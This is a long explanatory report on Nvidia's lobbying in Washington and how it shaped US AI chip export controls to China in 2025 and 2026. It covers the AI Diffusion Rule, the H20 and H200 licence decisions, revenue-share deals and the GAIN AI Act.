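The money at stake for Nvidia rose enough to explain a fiftyfold increase in its lobbying over three years, but its market share did not. The AI boom multiplied Nvidia's sales, and the Biden administration tightened the chip rules twice, in December 2024 and January 2025. This is some evidence that wealth explains more of Nvidia's lobbying than concentration does.

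### Eleven minutes of revenue

Nvidia is still not one of the biggest spenders on lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic, a much younger company that develops AI models, also spent more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

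Nvidia's lobbying budget is tiny compared with its revenue. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, a rate at which it takes in a year's lobbying budget in 11 minutes. About 63% of that revenue was operating profit, so if lobbying saved a thousandth of the quarter's sales, the profit on those sales would cover the 2025 lobbying budget about seven times over.

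Nvidia has a lot at stake and could easily spend more on lobbying, but it may not need to, partly because much of its influence never appears in its lobbying reports. Federal law requires organisations that lobby to disclose every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and institutions they covered, and who did the lobbying, but not what they asked for. The law generally counts a person as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the client, so a chief executive can meet the president without counting as one.

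Nvidia also calculates its lobbying spending under a definition in the tax code. Within the executive branch, that definition covers only contacts with the most senior officials, so a phone call to an ordinary licensing officer at BIS may not count. OpenAI and Anthropic use the broader definition in the lobbying law, so their totals are only roughly comparable to Nvidia's.

The disclosures are more useful as a guide to Nvidia's priorities. For the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA (2026) listed five subject areas, including energy, competition policy and defence, but named particular bills in only one of them, trade. Besides the annual defence bill (the NDAA), they were:

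- the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of checking where exported chips are;
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip sales to China and other rivals;
- the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent through the cloud.

### Who does the lobbying?

Nvidia went from four lobbyists in 2022 to 34 in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. CBS describes the 34 as being on Nvidia's payroll, but Nvidia's filing for early 2026 lists only five people, so most of the others must work for outside firms. CBS does not explain the $10 million in its headline, which is more than the total that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) spent on lobbying in 2025 (less than $7 million).

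Four of those five have held government posts. David Shahoulian was chief counsel to a House Judiciary subcommittee and an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Flynn Rico-Johnson advised a member of the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025, after several years working for Democrats in Congress. Stewart Barber worked in the White House and the office of the US Trade Representative during Trump's first term. Zachary Isakowitz was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House.

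Nvidia also hires outside firms whose lobbyists have worked in government. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025 and put five lobbyists on the account. One had handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, and two had worked for Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee that drafts the NDAA. Another firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia. They include former aides to the House leaders of both parties, according to Legis1.

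In August 2026 Nvidia was also reported to have hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official and head of government affairs at Intel, as its chief external affairs officer. Former officials know how an agency makes decisions and which staff will work on a rule, though Baumgartner and colleagues found only a weak link between employing former officials and lobbying success.

### Whose association is it?

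SIA has been in Washington much longer than Nvidia's own team. Five entrepreneurs founded it in 1977, and its members account for 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, according to ventureLAB's *Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA)*. CBS reports that SIA spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, the most in its history, including $250,000 for outside firms.

The quarterly filings are consistent with that total but show only modest growth. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) reported spending $370,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. It reported $500,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $450,000 in the first quarter of 2026, when Nvidia spent nearly three times as much.

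Goldman writes that Nvidia used to leave much of its advocacy to trade associations. Bombardini and Trebbi's work would predict that a company with a distinctive product lobbies in its own name, as Nvidia now does. But CUDA made Nvidia's chips distinctive long before 2025, so the size of the stakes probably contributed to the change too.

Nvidia's critics say that it also took over SIA. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, has sat on SIA's board since 2018. A former SIA official, whom CBS does not name, said that Teter "came to really dominate the association" and that others grew frustrated because SIA merely echoed Nvidia. The official also said that SIA staff could not even acknowledge the government's national security concerns in writing, because Nvidia would overrule them.

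SIA did not respond to CBS. An Nvidia spokesperson said that Teter "is forthright and engages in respectful back-and-forth" on issues critical to the company. Nvidia's policy, *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), says that a seat on an association's board does not mean Nvidia agrees with the association's positions. It also requires the general counsel's approval before anyone lobbies on Nvidia's behalf, so Teter's involvement in lobbying is part of his job.

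SIA's filings cannot settle the dispute. For the first quarter of 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) listed two of the export-control bills that Nvidia named, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. It also listed the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia had lobbied on that bill a few months earlier. But other SIA members also sell to China and had their own reasons to oppose tighter controls. SIA also lobbied on bills about chipmaking equipment, which Nvidia does not sell, and on tax credits, visas and chemical regulation.

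Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, one of the few critics CBS quotes by name, said that SIA had been "very opposed" to bills that would tighten the controls. SIA's opposition doesn't show whether Nvidia captured the association or just agreed with its other members. The allegation about the deleted wording would be stronger evidence of capture if accurate, because it would mean that some people at SIA wanted a more conciliatory position and Nvidia stopped them. But it rests on one unnamed person's account.

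It is also unclear how much of SIA's lobbying Nvidia pays for. ICCR, a coalition of investors, has published a shareholder resolution asking Nvidia to disclose more. According to the resolution, Cisco, Intel, Qualcomm and Salesforce already tell shareholders how much of their payments to trade associations goes to lobbying.

Nvidia has built its lobbying team partly from people who learned the subject while representing the whole industry at SIA. Isakowitz was still on SIA's list of lobbyists for the third quarter of 2025 and later appeared on Nvidia's. Barber lobbied for SIA in 2023 and later for Intel.

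### Calls and meetings

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, kept out of most political arguments until 2025. He endorsed neither candidate in the 2024 election. When Wired asked him in December 2024 about new controls on chipmaking equipment, he said that interactions with the Biden administration "have been great", and the audience laughed.

A year later Huang was a regular visitor to the White House. He attended a dinner there for the Saudi crown prince in November 2025. On 3 December he met President Trump and, separately, the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. The Los Angeles Times article *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reports that Senator John Kennedy, who was at the committee meeting, remained sceptical about selling advanced chips to China. Democrats, who were not invited, called for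 Huang to testify in public.

Huang also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, argues that this lets him lobby Trump personally on AI policy. This access matters more for export controls than for most laws, because a company that persuades the president may not need to persuade Congress. Huang's meetings also add little or nothing to Nvidia's reported lobbying spending.

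Three people familiar with Teter's contacts told CBS that he was in regular touch with the officials who run the export controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeff Kessler. Two of the three said he sometimes called the officials several times a day. A former Commerce official said that Teter often raised his voice with staff and tried to intimidate them, and that at a meeting during the Biden administration he called one of them "un-American" for asking about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. In response to the CBS report, Nvidia described his conduct as respectful. The Commerce Department did not comment.

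Few companies have such frequent calls with officials at this level, whether or not the disputed claims about his manner are true. The calls let Nvidia answer objections before officials settle on a draft, which is when pressure counts in Groll and O'Halloran's model. Concentration also helps Nvidia get this access, because a commerce secretary can take calls from the one company that makes most of the world's AI chips but could not take them from a thousand chipmakers.

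### Donations, gifts and factories

Political donations have played a small part. American law forbids companies to give money directly to federal candidates, but a company or association can set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary contributions and passes them on. SIA's PAC raised $33,416 and spent $9,500 in the first half of 2025, according to ProPublica's *Semiconductor Industry Association Pac (Sia Pac)*. Its largest recipient, McCaul, received $11,000 over ten years, which is too little to explain much about his or anyone else's vote.

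Nvidia had no PAC of its own until August 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* says eligible employees can each give the new PAC up to $5,000 a year, and that it will support candidates from both parties.

Companies can also please politicians in ways that the spending totals leave out. Nvidia has reportedly given money towards Trump's White House ballroom, and SIA honoured Lutnick at an event in March. Neither proves that anyone received a favour. Such gestures may only keep a company on good terms with an administration, but that is valuable to a company that needs export licences.

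Promises of investment probably give Nvidia more influence than its lobbying spending does. The company has committed to building AI supercomputers entirely in the United States. Legis1 notes that Arizona's Democratic senators, Mark Kelly and Ruben Gallego, celebrated the commitment. TSMC's American factories are in their state. This is a mild form of structural power, since the senators now have a reason to worry about rules that might hurt Nvidia. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to build there, so the investment would not be a lobbying expense even if the law counted investments made to gain influence.

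Some politicians own Nvidia shares, so they gain personally when the company's value rises. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describes the stock as among the most popular in Congress.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

In January 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed, in its own name, the Biden administration's new proposal to limit chip exports to most of the world. The proposal exempted 18 close allies and aimed to stop China from obtaining chips through other countries. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret". He argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for American security. He also praised the first administration of Trump, who had not yet returned to office, for letting companies "compete and win on merit".

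Nvidia's argument has two main parts. The first is that foreign sales pay for research. Chip designers spend heavily on each new generation before selling any of it, so a company with more customers can afford to develop a better chip, which also benefits American buyers. If the United States gives up a large market, its companies lose some of the income that keeps them ahead.

The other part of the argument is that the controls help create the rival they are meant to hold back. Developers who write AI programs for Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and their work makes the chips more useful to other customers. If Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's instead. Huawei would then have a protected home market, a growing library of software and eventually a product it could sell abroad.

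Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with the argument about research. In the quarter to October 2025, its operating expenses, which include research, were $5.8 billion. Its operating profit, after those expenses and production costs, was $36.0 billion. It returned $37.0 billion to shareholders in the nine months to October. Nvidia could lose a large share of its sales and still afford its current research, though this might change if the AI boom ended.

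The argument about developers does not depend on Nvidia's profits, but its weak point is the assumption that Huawei could meet the demand. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking tools limit how many advanced chips Huawei's manufacturers can produce. If Huawei can already sell every chip it gets, Nvidia's sales to China would add to the country's computing power without taking customers from Huawei. Those sales would hold Huawei back if it could make many more chips but lacked buyers. Even if Huawei's chips are scarce, Chinese developers have some reason to learn its software, because they cannot count on getting other chips.

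## Did lobbying change US chip export policy in 2025 and early 2026?

*With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out*, an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article published in Mint, reports that US controls on selling advanced technology to China generally grew tougher in Trump's first term and under Biden. In April 2025, the second Trump administration also restricted Nvidia's main product for China. But in May it withdrew a rule that Nvidia had attacked, in July it lifted the April restriction, and in December it approved the sale of a much better chip to China. Other things were also changing in Washington, so although the timing suggests that Nvidia's lobbying was decisive, it doesn't prove it.

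### Designing chips to fit the rules

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. These exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models.

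A year later BIS began testing chips on total processing performance (the score with a threshold of 4,800) and performance density, which is roughly that score divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 failed the new test, and within weeks Nvidia announced the H20. The H20 does far fewer calculations per second than the H100, but its fast memory makes it good at inference, which means running a finished model for users. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, tightened its rules on chipmaking tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, but the H20 stayed legal.

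Nvidia had less need to lobby against export rules while it could redesign its chips to comply and keep selling to China, which may help explain why it spent so little in Washington in these years. By December 2025, redesigning chips was no longer enough. BIS had restricted the H20 as well, and Huang was telling reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade the chips that we sell to China" because customers there would not accept them, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025).

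Comparing the Biden and Trump administrations cannot show whether lobbying changed export policy, because the president and Nvidia's lobbying spending changed at the same time. Nvidia spent little on lobbying while the Biden administration tightened the rules and a lot while the Trump administration loosened them. The individual decisions of 2025 are more informative.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the proposal that Nvidia denounced that month. The rule exempted the 18 allies and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Companies could send chips to most other countries, usually through data centres that BIS had approved in advance, but only up to a limit on total computing power for each company in each country. The rule also restricted Chinese customers' use of cloud computing in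 other countries.

Goldman notes that the middle group included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. It also included the Gulf states, where Nvidia was pursuing large data-centre projects. Nvidia wanted the whole rule withdrawn. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, called it a "legal morass" and backed Huang's effort to persuade Trump to allow freer sales around the world, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign*. Huang and Trump appeared together at a White House event on 30 April. On 13 May, as the 120-day public comment period was ending, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate American export controls, which also suited Nvidia.

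Nvidia got the repeal it wanted, but this decision is the easiest to explain without lobbying. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration had no particular reason to keep a rule that its predecessor issued in its last week. Goldman also pointed out in January that Trump might want to trade chip licences for concessions from countries in the middle group, which would be easier without fixed limits.

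### The H20 ban and its reversal

By April 2025, officials had been preparing restrictions on the H20 for months. DeepSeek's success in January had alarmed Congress, and in February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip. Chinese companies expected restrictions and bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year.

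On Friday 4 April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then put its plan to restrict H20 exports on hold, according to two unnamed sources in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). One source said the change followed Nvidia's promise to invest in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang and Trump spoke at the dinner.

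The report appeared on 9 April, the same date as an Nvidia securities filing that the Congressional Research Service cites for the new licence requirement on H20 sales to China. If the administration did back off after the dinner, it changed its mind again within days. The episode shows the risk of using timing as evidence, because on the morning of 9 April it would have looked like a clear case of successful lobbying.

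Mint reports that Huang kept lobbying officials in both Washington and Beijing for months. He gave Trump the company's usual argument that restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-reliance, and said that Nvidia would invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. In July, shortly after he met Trump again, the administration decided to let China buy the H20 after all.

China made concessions at about the same time. Beijing approved a $35 billion deal between American makers of chip software after delaying it for about a year, and suspended an inquiry into an acquisition Nvidia had already completed. According to Mint, Chinese leaders hoped both steps would encourage Huang to keep lobbying for looser controls.

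Early in August Huang went back to the White House to settle the licences. Trump asked for 20% of the revenue from the Chinese sales, and they agreed on Huang's offer of 15%. AMD got the same terms for its MI308 chip. White House technology staff had not vetted the revenue share before Trump raised it. At the August meeting Huang also drew Trump a diagram to show that tariffs would work against the president's goal of making more chips in America. Shortly afterwards Trump said that technology companies investing in the United States would be exempt from a planned tariff of roughly 100% on imported chips.

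Huang had a clear financial reason to agree to pay. If the H20 earned Nvidia's usual operating profit of about 63 cents on each dollar of sales, the company would keep 48 cents after giving the government 15. Without a licence, it would earn nothing on those sales. Nvidia had still not wanted to pay, and a month earlier the administration had seemed ready to allow the sales for free.

The payment was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging a fee to consider a licence application.

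### The H200

H20 sales had hardly begun when Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip and urged companies to avoid it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes this to anger at Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Some analysts thought China was holding out for a better chip. China's refusal helped Nvidia make its next request, because Huang could now argue that a weak chip would win no customers.

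Nvidia first tried to sell a scaled-down version of Blackwell, then its newest chip generation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked this before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not the most advanced Blackwells.

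The administration then considered the H200, which is older than Blackwell but almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, backed it as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead in AI. Huang discussed it with Trump on 3 December. Five days later Trump announced that "approved customers" in China could buy the H200 and that the US government would receive 25%. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip; five months earlier, the administration had approved the H20, which Lutnick called the company's fourth-best.

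Lutnick later said on CNBC that Trump and Huang had discussed the H200 "more than a dozen times". Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump* cites Lutnick as saying that Huang again argued it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology.

Teter described the negotiations similarly to House members in a closed interview in December 2026. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said that Trump had personally negotiated the government's share with Huang. Meeks said Teter also described warning Nvidia that it had no legal way simply to hand over its profits. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* quotes Meeks's account. Meeks is a political opponent of the president, and Teter's own words are not public.

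The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains how the administration found another way to collect the money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could in principle ship it straight to China. A new BIS rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. That meant importing them, and on 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on such chips. The tariff exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so it fell mainly or entirely on chips bound for other countries.

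A court might decide that this is an export tax under another name. But it is unclear who could bring the case. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders did sue in January 2026, but only to see the company's records.

### Who wrote the conditions?

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a performance score below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the level at which controls begin. Applicants had to show that sales to China would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the buyer screened its own customers, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The 21,000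 figure comes from the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide to the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Nvidia tried to influence these conditions as well. In January, Teter spoke on a call with more than a dozen officials, according to details obtained by the news outlet Semafor and summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). He said he had met with Trump and Huang about the exports and that the president wanted "this to go fast". The draft terms would have required Nvidia to identify its buyers' cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first condition a deal-killer, and Nvidia asked to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, a purchase that would have cost billions of dollars.

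Teter also testified, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler gave him the proposed conditions. Nvidia showed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and these companies suggested edits. Kessler then asked Teter to explain the Chinese companies' position to American officials on a call, which may have been the one Semafor described. Agencies often ask companies whether a condition is workable, and BIS called such consultation routine, but regulators less often hear from the buyers they are trying to restrict through the company that wants to sell to them.

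It is unclear how much of this Nvidia won. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that nobody outside government knew if Commerce had adopted the Chinese companies' changes. The published rule still requires exporters to identify their customers' remote users in listed countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Nvidia did not get that idea dropped entirely. But BIS can attach further conditions to each licence, and those are mostly secret.

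### Licences without sales

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records for the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Nvidia, AMD and other sellers had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, or 26%, across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

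| Buyer | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

The Pentagon lists all four companies as having links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Other approvals went to companies such as ByteDance and Didi. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell the same number to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure looks like a limit on what each seller could send to each buyer. If so, BIS kept some control over the quantity even after Trump had decided to allow the sales.

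These are approvals, and very few of the chips seem to have reached China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the records mark the large orders it lists as "not shipped". Warren told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips" to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but she was apparently counting approvals as sales, and the total also includes AMD's chips.

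On 24 February 2026 a Commerce official told the House that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports. By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July Kessler said that shipments had started but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the time the committee published the records, according to a company statement in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

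Nvidia won the policy but got little revenue from it, partly because a sale needs permission from two governments. Within weeks of the H200 announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline reproduced in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips where they can, so it has reason to allow only the imports that its own industry cannot replace. American licensing also took more than half a year, by Nvidia's account, and came with strict conditions. A Chinese company planning a data centre could not be sure that the chips would arrive, or that Washington would allow it to buy more.

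Nvidia's market power let it make Trump an offer that few other companies could match, but Nvidia could not make Beijing accept the result. China also had leverage over Nvidia. When China approved Nvidia's takeover of another company in 2020, it set conditions on how Nvidia must supply Chinese customers. In September 2025, it announced that Nvidia had broken them.

### What else could explain the decisions?

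Nvidia lobbied for looser controls, and the administration loosened them three times. Something other than lobbying may have caused those decisions, though, and each of the main explanations implies different timing and content for the rule changes.

| Explanation | When the rules should change | What the decisions should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lobbying | Soon after the company presses officials | Close to what Nvidia asked for |
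| Trump's own views | Once, early in 2025 | Consistent treatment of the same chip |
| Trump's advisers | When one side wins an internal argument | Compromises between sales and security |
| Trade bargaining with China | Around negotiations with Beijing | Things China wants, in exchange for something |
| The wish for revenue | When the government secures a payment | As many sales as possible |

Revenue is the easiest explanation to rule out as the main cause. The administration decided to allow H20 sales in July, and Trump asked for a share of the money only in August. Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule raised no revenue. If the government had mainly wanted its 25% of H200 sales, it would have approved more than 26% of the chips that companies asked to ship. The prospect of revenue may have made the H200 decision easier to defend, but it explains the terms of the deals better than the decisions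 to allow the sales.

Trump's own views explain the end of the Diffusion Rule fairly well but the H20 decisions poorly. His first administration put Huawei on the Entity List, and his second restricted the H20 before allowing it. Someone or something changed his mind between April and July. Throughout, he was willing to trade a restriction for money or investment. That made Huang's $500 billion offer more useful than it would have been with a president who left export controls to security officials.

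The evidence for trade bargaining is stronger. The H20 reversal came during talks with Beijing, when BIS was reportedly holding back other measures against China. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia and AMD’s ‘special treatment’ from Trump*, writes that the United States granted the licences in exchange for looser Chinese controls on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. The Congressional Research Service links the magnets to a different concession, the lifting of licence requirements on chip-design software that July. Both accounts could be right if all of these controls were open to negotiation. The H200 approval came a few weeks after the summit in South Korea, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) presents it as following from that meeting.

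But bargaining is a weak explanation for why China got these particular chips. Chinese officials were reportedly asking for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei make more of its own accelerators. The administration instead let Nvidia sell finished accelerators that compete with Huawei's, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them. If the approvals were concessions to China, the United States offered something Nvidia wanted to sell instead of something China wanted more. Beijing's resistance may have been a negotiating tactic, as some analysts thought, so this evidence weakens the bargaining explanation but does not refute it.

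The advisers' role is harder to separate from lobbying, because an adviser who repeats a company's argument may have learned it from the company or may have agreed with it already. The choice of the H200 looks like a compromise between officials such as Sacks and Lutnick, who favoured exports, and others such as Rubio, who had blocked Blackwell. That fits the third row of the table better than the first, since Nvidia had asked for more. But Lutnick's public case for selling to China was nearly the same as Huang's private one, and Lutnick credited Huang with making that case to the president. A former Commerce official quoted by CBS News says colleagues believed Teter's calls had led the department to put Nvidia's success above national security.

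According to Phenomenal World, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips when the administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025. By July, both Lutnick and Sacks were defending a version of that idea. Huang may have privately persuaded senior officials, or the officials' views may have shifted first and companies then felt free to speak.

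### How much did lobbying matter?

The strongest evidence for Nvidia's influence comes from insiders' accounts. Commerce Secretary Lutnick described Huang's conversations with Trump about the H200, and Mint reports that many people attributed the H20 reversal to Huang. These witnesses have their own motives. Lutnick's statement that Trump heard a strategic argument a dozen times makes the decision sound carefully considered, as Nvidia would also like it to sound. Still, several accounts from people with different interests agree that Trump and Huang personally settled the most important terms.

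The short time between the meetings and the decisions is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. If Huang and Trump discussed the H200 more than a dozen times in a few months, almost any decision would have come soon after one of those conversations. The meeting on 3 December would be much stronger evidence if it had been their only one.

The donations raise the same problem. Warren has suggested that Nvidia bought its success with $1 million for Trump's inauguration, $1 million for the Mar-a-Lago dinner and $25 million for the White House ballroom. Huang told House members that the ballroom gift came before the H200 approval, according to The New Republic. But the H20 restriction came within days of the dinner, so the dinner payment, at least, did not prevent it.

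Nvidia's defeats show that it did not control export policy. It could not prevent the restriction on the H20 or get approval for its scaled-down Blackwell chip, it had to give up a growing share of its sales, and BIS approved only about a quarter of the H200-class chips that the industry asked to ship. But Trump also settled for a 15% share after first demanding 20%, and he approved a chip far more powerful than the one his administration had restricted eight months before.

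Lobbying was probably a necessary part of the H200 decision and an important part of the H20 reversal, but the government might well have rescinded the Diffusion Rule without it. Nvidia's campaign worked only because the president wanted to make deals and some senior advisers favoured exports, and trade talks with China gave them all a reason to act. The government's own analysis from before each decision would be better evidence. If officials had concluded that the H200 was safe to sell before Huang made his case, lobbying would look much less important. In December 2025 Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision.

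The outcome fits poorly with Culpepper's theory that business power declines when the public pays attention. Nvidia did well on the highly visible question of whether China could buy its chips, but it is unclear how well it did on the obscure conditions. One reason may be that the decision belonged to the president, so Huang did not have to persuade the many members of Congress who opposed the sales.

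AMD's position fits Olson's argument better. AMD received approval for the MI308 and MI325X alongside Nvidia's chips, although it was Huang who negotiated with Trump. The BIS rule covered any chip below the same performance limit, so AMD benefited from a campaign that Nvidia had enough at stake to run alone.

Nvidia's dominance also exposed it to government pressure. Trump said in July 2025 that, before he got to know Huang, he had considered breaking up the company because of its market share. He could also set a price for access to China in one conversation because nearly all the money would come from two firms.

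## Do the firms that make and buy AI chips want the same rules?

AMD also benefited from Nvidia's campaign in Washington because both companies wanted to sell chips to China. Nvidia's American customers had less reason to welcome it, because when Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, a chip sold to Alibaba is one that Microsoft or Amazon cannot have. In 2025 some of these customers backed a bill, the GAIN AI Act, that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones.

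### Who gains when chips stay at home?

Suppose Nvidia can make 1,000 chips. At $40,000 each, American buyers want 900 of them and Chinese buyers want the other 100, so Nvidia takes in $40 million. If the government bans the Chinese sales, Nvidia has to cut its price to sell all 1,000 chips to Americans. If the price falls to $30,000, Nvidia's revenue falls to $30 million. The American buyers get 100 more chips and pay $6 million less in total.

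But if American customers are already waiting for chips at the current price of $40,000, they will buy the 100 chips and Nvidia will lose nothing that year. It will lose sales later if supply catches up with demand and Chinese developers have learned to do without its chips.

AI developers gain from cheaper or more plentiful computing power too, and a ban also slows their Chinese competitors. Anthropic has few Chinese customers to lose. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, said it had barred access from China and, since September 2025, had refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

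Whether cloud companies support a rule depends largely on which exports it restricts, because they also build data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited the chips they could send to most countries. The next month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, joined Nvidia in asking the Trump administration to reconsider it. Microsoft was then developing data centres in the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries subject to a limit, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Oracle (2025), another cloud company, called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable". Anthropic disagreed, and in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) it asked the Commerce Department to maintain and strengthen the controls.

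Early in 2025 Nvidia and its largest customers were on the same side, but by November Microsoft and Amazon were supporting a bill that Nvidia was trying to block.

### Fifteen days to buy

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the amendment's text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) in September, Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while manufacturers used scarce capacity to supply China.

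Under that text, a company that wanted to sell an advanced chip to China would first have to publish the price and quantity. Americans would then have at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have to give them preference. To get a licence, the company would also have to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American orders for the chip or a comparable one;
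- it did not foresee that the export would cause a backlog or reduce production for Americans;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better terms.

Without the certificate, BIS would have to refuse the licence.

The rule on backlogs was probably a bigger threat to Nvidia than the 15-day wait. Few American buyers would want an H20 when they could buy a better chip, so Nvidia could expect most H20s to go unclaimed. But a waiting list for a better chip might still block H20 exports if BIS considered the two chips comparable. If American demand stayed ahead of supply for years, a rule about which customers come first could work as an export ban. A smaller supplier with no waiting list might still be able to export.

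SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer (2025), told congressional leaders that the requirements would be impossible to meet. He argued that any American could delay a sale indefinitely by signalling an interest in buying, and that BIS might treat the normal time it takes to make a chip as a backlog. He also objected that sellers would have to publish confidential information, and that the bill extended to chips for games consoles and to more than 140 new countries.

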